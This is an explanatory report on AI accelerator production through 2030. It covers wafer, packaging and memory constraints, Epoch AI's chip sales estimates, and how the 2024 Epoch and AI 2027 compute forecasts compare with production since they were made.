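# AI chip production through 2030: forecasts and limits

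## What goes into an AI chip, and how many are made today?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and chips from AMD and Huawei. Developers train a large model by running many thousands of these chips together for weeks or months, so the world's output of chips limits the size of the largest training run and how many people can use the finished models. Forecasters disagree about how fast that output can grow before 2030 and which part of the supply chain would limit it. Both questions depend on how manufacturers make chips and how many they sell now. Most of the public numbers come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI.

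### From wafer to finished chip

A chip such as Nvidia's B200 starts on a logic wafer, a disc of silicon 12 inches across. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with roughly 90% of the world's capacity for work this fine, prints the computing circuits onto the wafer using a process from its N5 or N3 family. The names refer to 5 and 3 nanometres, but the numbers are labels for generations more than measurements. Each wafer yields dozens of usable pieces, called dies. Nvidia's Hopper chips (H100 and H200) and newer Blackwell chips (B200 and B300) are made with N5-family processes, as is Amazon's Trainium2. Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 already use N3, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will too.

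A logic die is of little use unless data reaches it quickly, so designers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply in quantity. TSMC then joins the logic and memory using a packaging process called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), CoWoS places the die and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far denser and shorter connections than ordinary packaging.

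Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and that CoWoS packaging happens about 8 weeks before, with the memory in hand by the time packaging begins. A chip that ships at the end of June would therefore have used TSMC's logic lines in early March and its packaging lines in early May. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its components data uses a shorter lag for logic, 10 weeks with a range of 8 to 14, because that lag begins when TSMC completes the wafer. Testing and cutting the wafer then take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more.

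None of the three inputs can stand in for another. Suppose each chip needs an amount *w* of logic wafer, *m* of memory and *p* of packaging capacity, and suppliers can provide *W*, *M* and *P* in a year. Then

chips per year ≤ min(*W*/*w*, *M*/*m*, *P*/*p*).

If the industry has enough logic for 12 million chips, packaging for 10 million and memory for 8 million, it can ship only 8 million, and doubling the packaging lines would not increase that number. A failed packaging attempt can also scrap the die and the memory already attached. The scarcest input can change over time. Epoch AI finds that it was packaging in late 2024 and memory during 2025.

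The amounts *w*, *m* and *p* depend on the chip's design. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and the H200 has 141, so the same supply of memory is enough for about half as many B300s. The number of chips produced can fall even as their total computing power rises.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Different AI chips are usually counted in units of one familiar chip. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert a quantity of another chip, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations because developers now widely use them to run models and, at the major laboratories,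 to train them. Using another number format would usually change the ratios only slightly.

In Epoch AI's sales table from January 2026, a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, while the H20, a cut-down Hopper chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15.

H100e is based on chips' specification sheets and leaves out memory and communication between chips, which both matter a good deal in use. An H200 counts the same as an H100 despite having 76% more memory. Epoch AI estimates that total memory bandwidth shipped (the rate at which chips can read from their HBM) has grown by 4.0 to 4.5 times a year, faster than H100e in the same database. Communication matters because a large model runs across many chips that must keep exchanging results. Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages list an Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, which adds memory and communication to the comparison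 for inference, the running of finished models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. H100e therefore probably understates how much more work new chips can do for users. It is still the natural unit for the size of training runs, which people measure in total arithmetic operations.

### More chips and faster chips

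Total H100e sold is the number of chips times the average computing power of each, so the growth factors multiply. If a company sells 1.5 times as many chips as last year and each is twice as fast, it has sold three times as much computing power. Adding up the Epoch AI table for the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 gives the following split between growth in the number of chips and growth in computing power per chip.

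| | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All designers: chips sold | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.20 |
| All designers: H100e per chip | 0.60 | 1.44 | 2.39 |
| All designers: total H100e | 1.36 million | 3.89 million | 2.86 |
| Nvidia: chips sold | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97 |
| Nvidia: H100e per chip | 0.78 | 2.30 | 2.94 |
| Nvidia: total H100e | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.85 |

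Nearly all of that year's growth came from faster chips. Nvidia sold slightly fewer units than the year before and almost three times the computing power. (Epoch AI later cut its Amazon figures, but leaving Amazon out altogether barely moves the result: 1.13 times the chips, each 2.52 times as powerful.)

Factories still had to grow, because a Blackwell chip contains two logic dies and a Hopper has one. Counted in dies, Nvidia's sales rose about 1.8 times, while computing power per die rose only about 1.6 times. A B300 offers about 2.5 times the operations of an H200 but needs twice the HBM, so a fixed supply of HBM provides only about a quarter more H100e when used in B300s instead of H200s. Some of the gain in average computing power per chip was also a one-time effect of slow chips leaving the mix, including Google's old TPU v5e and the H20, which the US government barred from sale to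 China in April 2025.

Nvidia changed chip generations between 2024 and 2025, which raises the share of that year's growth that came from faster chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which looked at the largest individual machines over a longer period, reports that their performance doubled every nine months through both more chips and better ones.

### What the sales record is made of

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from financial data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data explains that the Nvidia estimates start with the AI computing revenue the company reports each quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. Prices come from press reports and analysts, and for Hopper from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late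 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each.

Estimates for the other suppliers involve more guesswork. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's results, and the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's margin. Amazon has disclosed some Trainium2 volumes. For Huawei, the only estimates come from outside analysts.

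The model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers, compared with Huang's figure of 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% below his figure of 3 million. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the gap, such as a wrong split of revenue between the generations, but doesn't settle on one. This is a decent result for a method based on estimated prices, though Nvidia is the supplier with the best evidence.

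Most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate. Revisions have sometimes been as large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 a disclosure from Amazon cut the estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, and that in January new assumptions about which TPUs Google was buying raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%. The estimated world total is steadier because Nvidia makes up well over half of it.

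### The yearly flow and the accumulated stock

The flow of computing power is the amount that companies sell in a quarter or a year, and factory output limits it. The stock is all the computing power sold so far, minus whatever has worn out, and developers can use it for training runs.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100e. These chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the data centre. That estimate included only partial figures for the last months of 2025. Using data for the full year, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 20 million H100e sold by the end of December, up from about 16 million at the end of September. Sales in that last quarter were about 4.5 million H100e, based on the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell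 the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia supplied 2.96 million of these and Google 976,000.

Fewer chips are in operation than have been sold, because buyers have to install them first. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, a delay it had cut to weeks by late in the year. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the typical lag was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but sales are growing so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

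If annual sales multiply by *g* every year for long enough, the stock also multiplies by *g* each year, and the latest year's sales make up a share 1 − 1/*g* of it. At *g* = 2.5, that share is 60%. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because it is still small relative to new sales. This happened in 2025, when the stock tripled while sales were 2.7 times those of 2024. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million were sold that year.

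### Is growth slowing?

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 and a doubling time of 7 months. In October it reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means doubling every 9 months. (The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*.)

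Both growth rates, 3.3 and 2.5 times a year, are for the flow. The January page's calculation fits a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, although the page refers to "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the stock. The 3.3 rate covers a longer period that includes 2023, when Epoch AI finds that additions grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 multiplies sales by 37.5, and three years at 3.3 multiplies them by about 36. This is a rough check and not how Epoch AI derived its figure, but it shows that the two rates can describe the same history. The 2.5 rate is the better guide for projections because the 3.3 rate includes a surge that was over by 2024.

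Growth has slowed since 2023, but it is much less clear whether it has kept slowing since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it has, but the evidence is too weak to be statistically significant and may reflect a gap between Nvidia's chip generations. Nvidia had begun to ship Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. If a new generation brings a jump like Blackwell's, a quarter or two of sales just before it will make the trend look flatter than it is. Growth of 2.5 times a year is also not low by older standards. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in existence grew about 2.3 times a year from 2019, which suggests that 2023 was the exception.

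Google's purchases show why a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 65% more chips and 100% more computing power than in the previous quarter, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful. Newer models were arriving at the time; CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i during its fiscal third quarter. The doubling in computing power implies about 1 million H100e in the second quarter, hardly more than Google took at the end of 2025. The third-quarter total was 2.5 times the 0.8 million H100e that the January table gives for Google a year earlier, which matches the growth rate for the whole industry.

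## How many chips did forecasters expect by 2030, and how have the forecasts fared?

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an analysis of whether electric power, chips, training data or communication delays between chips might stop training runs from growing. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The largest runs at the time used about 5e25 FLOP (a 5 followed by 25 zeros) and had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that pace would lead to 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run. Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size was probably feasible by 2030.

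### From wafers to a training run

Epoch AI's chip estimate starts with leading-edge wafers, which TSMC makes with its N5 and N3 processes. TSMC does not publish how many it makes, so Epoch AI divided the company's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price. The result was about 180,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024, and Epoch AI used a range of 100,000 to 330,000 to allow for error. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending rose about 15% a year and its total wafer capacity about 8%. If spending rose 50% a year instead, to match the growth TSMC expected in AI servers, the same ratio would give about 27% more capacity a year. Epoch AI projected growth of 5 to 20% a year for leading-edge wafers, which gives 10 million to 37 million wafers in total by 2030. It assumed that data centre GPUs would take about 20% of them. One wafer yields about 28 good H100 dies, so that share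 would produce roughly 56 million to 207 million dies of that size.

Epoch AI based its projection on growth in packaging and HBM, which were much tighter constraints than wafers. The 2 million H100s that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 needed only about 5% of N5 capacity, so the model used wafers only as a cap, which made little difference before 2030. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and its recent expansions had ranged from 30% to 100%. SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow 60% a year. After allowing for rising prices, demand forecasts implied similar or slower growth in the number of GPUs, about 35% a year from TSMC's outlook and 60% from AMD's. Epoch AI therefore projected that output of GPU dies would grow 30 to 100% a year.

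It also projected that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in the total computing power of the chips made each year, a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 annually. The two rates overlap a little, because some of the past speed gains came from using more silicon in each chip.

Converting chips to FLOP takes one formula:

size of run = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds.

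An H100 can perform about 2e15 8-bit operations per second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Epoch AI assumed 40% utilisation, which leaves 8e14 useful operations per second. Sixteen million H100e running for six months (about 1.6e7 seconds) therefore perform 1.6e7 × 8e14 × 1.6e7 ≈ 2e29 FLOP.

No lab would have all the world's chips, so Epoch AI also estimated the share that one training run could use. It thought a single lab might hold 10 to 40% of the stock, with 33% as its best guess for the largest holder, and assumed that about 80% of the lab's chips would be training new models. The 80% follows if serving a model takes as much compute as training it did, and each year's training takes four times as much as the last. In 2030 a lab would then need one unit of compute to serve its 2029 model and four to train the next, so training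 would use 80% of the total. Multiplying 33% by 80% gives 26% of the world's stock for one run, with a range of 16 to 40%. Runs would last two to nine months, since a lab that trains for longer falls behind on newer chips and methods.

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, H100e | 80 million | about 350 million | 1.6 billion |
| Chips in one run, H100e | 20 million | 100 million | 400 million |
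| Length of run | 2.4 months | 4.3 months | 6 months |
| Size of run, FLOP | 1e29 | 9e29 | 5e30 |

Epoch AI published the second and fourth rows. The other two are calculated from its published totals for the world's stock (2e30 to 4e31 FLOP per year), using the formula above. The low and high values are the ends of an 80% interval. Epoch AI also considered a scenario in which TSMC gave all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below to GPUs from 2024 on, with enough packaging and memory to match. This raised the low end tenfold and the high end fourfold, to a range of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP.

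The figure of 100 million appears twice in the analysis with different meanings. The median above is 100 million H100e all working on a single run of 9e29 FLOP. The second figure is the number of chips the world must make for a 2e29 FLOP run to be possible. That run needs almost 20 million H100e, and if one lab can get at most about 20% of production, the world has to produce about 100 million. So the median supply was about four and a half times what the fourfold trend required.

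Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first, and chips second. It estimated that the available power would allow runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. Cost is another reason to treat 9e29 FLOP as a limit on supply more than a plan. Epoch AI estimated that 30 million H100e would cost about $200 billion in 2030, so 100 million would cost more than $600 billion. For comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolated past growth and projected that the largest single machine in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts.

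### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) supplied the hardware numbers for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research within a few years. Its chip production forecast does not depend on the rest of the scenario, and its yearly figures make it easier to check than a range for 2030.

Dean expected raw packaging and HBM capacity to double each year. He divided that growth by about 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and taller memory stacks are harder to build, so he expected chip output to grow 1.65 times a year. He measured output by silicon area, so a chip with two dies counts twice. He assumed efficiency would improve by 35% a year, less than Epoch AI's 44% because he excluded gains from larger chips. Together, these rates mean that each year's chips would provide about 2.2 times as much computing power as the previous year's.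 On his numbers, the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

Dean expected wafers to become the constraint after 2027. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 output in 2023, so production could grow for years by taking a larger share of it. Once that share is large, growth depends on new factories, and Dean expected growth in chip output to slow from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year. If chip efficiency also keeps improving by 1.35 times a year, computing power would grow about 1.7 times a year.

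### Production since the forecasts

So far the industry has made more computing power than Dean expected. The comparison below uses Epoch AI's sales estimates and takes the 2025 figures from its later count.

| | Dean, April 2025 | Estimated sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million H100e | 1.3 million (Nvidia and Google only) |
| 2024 | 5 million | about 5 million |
| 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million |
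| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |

Only the 2025 figures were forecasts, and they were 10 to 15% too low. That is within the error of the sales estimates, but the forecast and estimated growth rates differ by more. Dean started from a stock of 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, which now looks too high, and forecast that it would roughly double in 2025, but it tripled. He forecast a total of 25 million for 2026. If sales grow 2.5 times this year, in line with the trend since 2024, the total will be about 32 million.

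The 2024 analysis gives no year-by-year forecast, but its growth rates imply growth by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Sales in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024, near the top of that range. Its near-term figure for Nvidia, which reflected analysts' expectations at the time, was 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. That was too low, as Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia sold 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year.

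Packaging explains much of this. Epoch AI takes year-end figures for CoWoS capacity from SemiWiki and TrendForce, since TSMC does not disclose them.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth at midpoints | 60% a year from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | 14,500 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times | 23,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times | 37,000 |

By the end of 2025, TSMC had nearly twice the capacity that 60% annual growth would have given it. Most of the difference came in 2024, when the plans were already to more than double capacity. The ranges allow for growth of 1.6 to 2.1 times in 2025, so TSMC may have done only slightly better than planned that year. Even at the lowest growth the ranges allow, capacity at least doubled each year on average over the two years, at or above the top of the 30 to 100% annual growth range that Epoch AI had used.

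Packaging grew in 2025 by about as much as Nvidia's sales counted in dies, which rose 1.8-fold while its sales counted in chips were flat. Epoch AI had forecast dies of a fixed size and noted that the number of chips could grow more slowly if designers began to put several dies in one package, as Nvidia did with Blackwell.

It is less clear whether the wafer assumptions have held up. Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped in 2025 used 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers worldwide. TSMC made 90% of them, or about 250,000 a month, up from 180,000 at the end of 2023, so its output grew by more than 20% a year. Some of the increase may have come from using existing lines more fully, since Dean cites reports that TSMC at times used as little as 70% of its capacity. The four largest designers took about 12% of the wafers, so the 20% share assumed through 2030 was reasonable for 2025 but will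 probably be too low later.

### How much of the stock can one lab use?

The forecasts did worse on the share of chips that a leading lab controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100e in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
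| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that to chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million chips. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between AI labs and other uses.

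OpenAI had 11 to 15% of the 12 to 16 million H100e in operation worldwide. That share is at the bottom of the 10 to 40% range and less than half the best guess of 33%. The best guess was for Google and was based partly on the assumption that Google had received 1 to 3.5 million TPU v5 chips by the start of 2024, with the faster v5p making up 10 to 90% of them. Epoch AI's later sales table lists about 830,000 TPU v5 chips, of which fewer than 2% were v5p.

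The larger error was to treat all of a company's chips as belonging to its AI lab. Google did own about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and products such as recommendation systems use some of the rest. Epoch AI also finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Much of that compute still serves customers other than the top labs.

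A company with a low share of the world's compute in 2025 could still have a high share by 2030. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold in 2025. In a simple example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Dean expected each of the leading two or three companies to have 15 to 20% by the end of 2027, which looks plausible. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

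The assumption that 80% of a lab's chips go to training has fared worst. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and final training runs accounted for 9.6% of that. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, whose figures come from their stock market filings, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is uncertain, and would be about 12% without it.

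These are shares of a year's spending, while the 80% is the share of chips used during a run. A lab that puts 80% of its chips into one run for 4.3 months uses about 29% of a year's compute on it. OpenAI's final runs took about 7% of its total compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI says that the company divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so if final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used about 5%. Using 5 to 7% of a year's compute within 4.3 months would occupy 13 to 20% of the chips. The true share could be somewhat higher, because final runs keep chips busier than experiments do. But OpenAI's total covers several final runs, so the share for the largest one would be smaller.

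The size of a run falls in proportion to this share. Keeping the median stock for 2030, a lab with a third of it, and a run of 4.3 months:

| Share of the lab's chips in the run | H100e in the run | Size of run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 million | 9e29 |
| 20% | 25 million | 2e29 |
| 13% | 16 million | 1.5e29 |
| 5% | 6 million | 6e28 |

If the lab uses 20% of its chips for the training run, roughly the share Dean assumed for the leading company in 2027, the median chip supply is only just enough for a run of 2e29 FLOP. If the lab also has 11% of the world's chips instead of 33%, the run shrinks to about 7e28 FLOP.

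The record so far suggests that labs don't stop their other work for one enormous run. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that a lab with a quarter of that year's 2 million H100s could do a run of 6e27 FLOP in six months. The largest known run it has listed since, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP, a twelfth as much. Labs now disclose little about training, so there may have been larger runs. Epoch AI was asking what is feasible, and a lab could stop its other work for a few months, but it needs experiments to find out what to put in the run, and serving users helps to pay for it.

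### Extending 2025 sales to 2030

The table below is a calculation, not a forecast. It starts with sales of 13 million H100e in 2025 and a stock of 20 million, and multiplies sales by a fixed factor each year. The factor of 2.5 is the measured trend since 2024, and 2.2 is about what Dean expected before wafers ran short. The last column uses his figures for the stock through 2027, then multiplies the stock by 1.7 each year, the rate implied by the slower growth in chip output he expected.

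| Millions of H100e | Sales at 2.2 | Stock at 2.2 | Sales at 2.5 | Stock at 2.5 | Stock with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 29 | 49 | 33 | 53 | 40 |
| 2027 | 63 | 112 | 81 | 134 | 100 |
| 2028 | 138 | 250 | 203 | 337 | 200 |
| 2029 | 304 | 554 | 508 | 845 | 370 |
| 2030 | 670 | 1,220 | 1,270 | 2,110 | 660 |

At either fixed rate, the stock passes 100 million in the second half of 2027, slightly ahead of Dean's date. By the end of 2030 it reaches 1.2 to 2.1 billion, compared with a median of about 350 million in the 2024 analysis. Part of that gap may be due to a difference in dates, because Epoch AI wrote "by 2030" without specifying a month. If it meant the start of the year, the comparable range is 554 to 845 million.

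More chips would partly make up for the smaller share used for training. If the leading lab in 2030 has 11% of the chip stock and uses 13% of its chips for a 4.3-month run, which is close to OpenAI's position in 2025, the stock at the end of 2029 would support a run of about 7e28 to 1e29 FLOP. The stock a year later would support about 1.6e29 to 2.8e29 FLOP. The original headline figure of 2e29 FLOP is therefore still possible, though for different reasons than those given in 2024, and only if sales keep growing this fast.

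If the performance of each square millimetre of chip grows by 1.35 times a year, as Dean assumed, then overall growth of 2.2 times a year would require about 11 times as much chip area in 2030 as in 2025, and growth of 2.5 times a year would require about 22 times as much. The largest designers used 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, so by 2030 they would need 1.4 to 2.6 times the entire 2025 output. Total output would reach only 2.5 times its 2025 level if it grew by 20% a year, the top of the range in the 2024 analysis, so the faster rate would leave no wafers for phones and ordinary computers.

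## Which input limits production now: packaging, memory or logic wafers?

Packaging and memory limited production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its 3 to 5 nanometre logic wafers. In March 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argued that the limit had become logic wafers from TSMC's N3 lines. As of late 2026, N3 wafers and memory both seem to be in short supply, and packaging less so, but the public numbers are too rough to show whether N3 or memory is tighter.

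### How Epoch AI built the 2025 estimate

Epoch AI starts with its estimates of how many chips each designer sold, then works out what those chips used:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Yield is the share of items that work, typically 50 to 85% for logic dies on advanced processes. Packaging yield appears in every line because a packaging failure wastes all three inputs. Sales figures leave out unsold chips, so Epoch AI adds them. They include about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025 and the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s it could no longer sell to China.

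Epoch AI divides these totals by world supply to get the shares. It estimates the supply for chips produced in 2025 at 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and about $31.6 billion of HBM. Most of the yields, prices and lags are uncertain, so Epoch AI calculates the shares many times, each time with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, and publishes the median. Its quarterly version of the estimate, which uses different lags, gives 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic for the same year.

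AI chip designers bought only 12% of logic wafers, so they could get more by outbidding the companies that make phone and PC chips. They couldn't do this for packaging or HBM because they were already buying nearly all of both. But a high share doesn't prove a shortage. Hardly anyone else needs CoWoS packaging, so AI designers would buy most of what was sold even if half the lines stood idle.

The quarterly figures are more informative for packaging because Epoch AI compares use with capacity. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then 83 to 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC added lines. Other designers used some of the remaining capacity, and some may have been unsuitable for the four designers' chips. Stocks of the older CoWoS-S type built up in mid-2025, while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed scarce.

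The four designers' share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI measures HBM supply by what suppliers sold, so we can see from this share who bought the memory, but not whether any production lines were idle. Part of the increase came from US export controls, which took effect in December 2024 and cut off Chinese buyers after a burst of stockpiling. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, which is better evidence of a shortage. Nvidia bought 69% of the world's HBM in 2025, up from 46%, so the shortage may have affected its competitors more.

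### The case that N3 wafers are now the limit

Phone chips dominated N3 production in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers together. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), describes how that changed within about a year. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 are joining the Google and AMD chips already on N3, and Google's eighth-generation TPUs and parts of AMD's MI400 will use it too. The processors that run alongside Rubin GPUs and many of the networking chips that connect them also need N3 wafers.

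SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. It expects TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other factories. TSMC can't install more machines because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space they need, and new buildings take years. Chiam and colleagues therefore expected supply to fall short for two years from March 2026.

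These are analysts' forecasts from the spring, and TSMC publishes no such breakdown. Some later evidence suggests a wider shortage of advanced logic. *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026), a Korean account of Samsung's earnings call, reports that in October Samsung said demand exceeded capacity for its own processes at 8 nanometres and below. Samsung expected to run those lines at over 100% too.

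The 60% is hard to square with Epoch AI's 12% until one sees that the two estimates count different things.

| | Epoch AI: about 12% | SemiAnalysis: just under 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026, forecast |
| Wafers in the total | N5 and N3 families, worldwide | TSMC's N3 family only |
| AI chips counted | Accelerators from four designers | Accelerators, their host CPUs and networking chips |

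A rough calculation puts both shares on a similar base, N3 and N5-family wafers combined. Epoch AI's 12% comes to about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC shipped 385,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which would be 1.54 million over a full year, and AI's 60% share of that would be about 920,000. Adding the 2.2 million N5-family wafers that Epoch AI estimates TSMC made in 2025 brings the total to 3.7 million, of which AI's N3 wafers alone would be about 25%. AI's share has therefore roughly doubled on the broad measure, and the rest of the gap between 12% and 60% comes from looking only at N3. The 25% leaves out Blackwell, which still uses N5-family wafers and which SemiAnalysis expected to outsell Rubin in 2026.

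The narrow measure is still the right one for the next two years, since a designer can't move a finished N3 design to an N5 line. If AI's share of N3 rises from 60% to 86%, its supply of N3 wafers grows by about 40% even if TSMC adds no capacity. After that, taking every remaining N3 wafer would add only another 16%.

Smartphones use the largest share of other N3 wafers in 2026, about 437,000 by SemiAnalysis's estimate. If phone makers gave up a quarter of them, TSMC would have about 109,000 wafers for AI. SemiAnalysis calculates that these would be enough for about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPU v7s. For comparison, Nvidia sold about 1 million AI chips of all kinds in the third quarter of 2025.

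Those 0.7 million Rubins would also need packaging and memory. SemiAnalysis's 50% increase over the B200 implies 288 gigabytes of HBM per Rubin, or about 200 million gigabytes in total. That is nearly 5% of the HBM demand that SemiAnalysis's figures imply for 2026.

### Why more HBM means less ordinary memory

Memory makers produce the dies for HBM on the same lines as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026. Each extra gigabyte of HBM4 therefore takes up capacity that could have produced almost four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

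HBM makes up only about 9% of the DRAM bits that SemiAnalysis expects buyers to want in 2026, but it takes about 22 to 28% of wafer capacity because each bit needs three to four times the area. If total capacity grew by 22% in 2027 and memory makers used all of the increase for HBM, HBM output would rise by about 80 to 100%, and everyone else would get no more memory than in 2026. If new chips also delivered a quarter more computing power per gigabyte, as the B300 does compared with the H200, total computing power could grow by 2.2 to 2.5 times. That would just keep pace with recent growth, and memory makers have little reason to allocate capacity this way.

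Memory suppliers have little reason to convert lines to HBM because ordinary DRAM has become so profitable. HBM used to earn much better margins, but SemiAnalysis reported in March that margins on ordinary DRAM had come close to those on contracted HBM or passed them. It predicted that buyers would have to pay more for HBM in the 2027 contracts. Micron has since agreed much higher HBM prices for 2027, which narrowed the gap with ordinary DRAM margins, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*, a Chinese account of the company's autumn earnings call.

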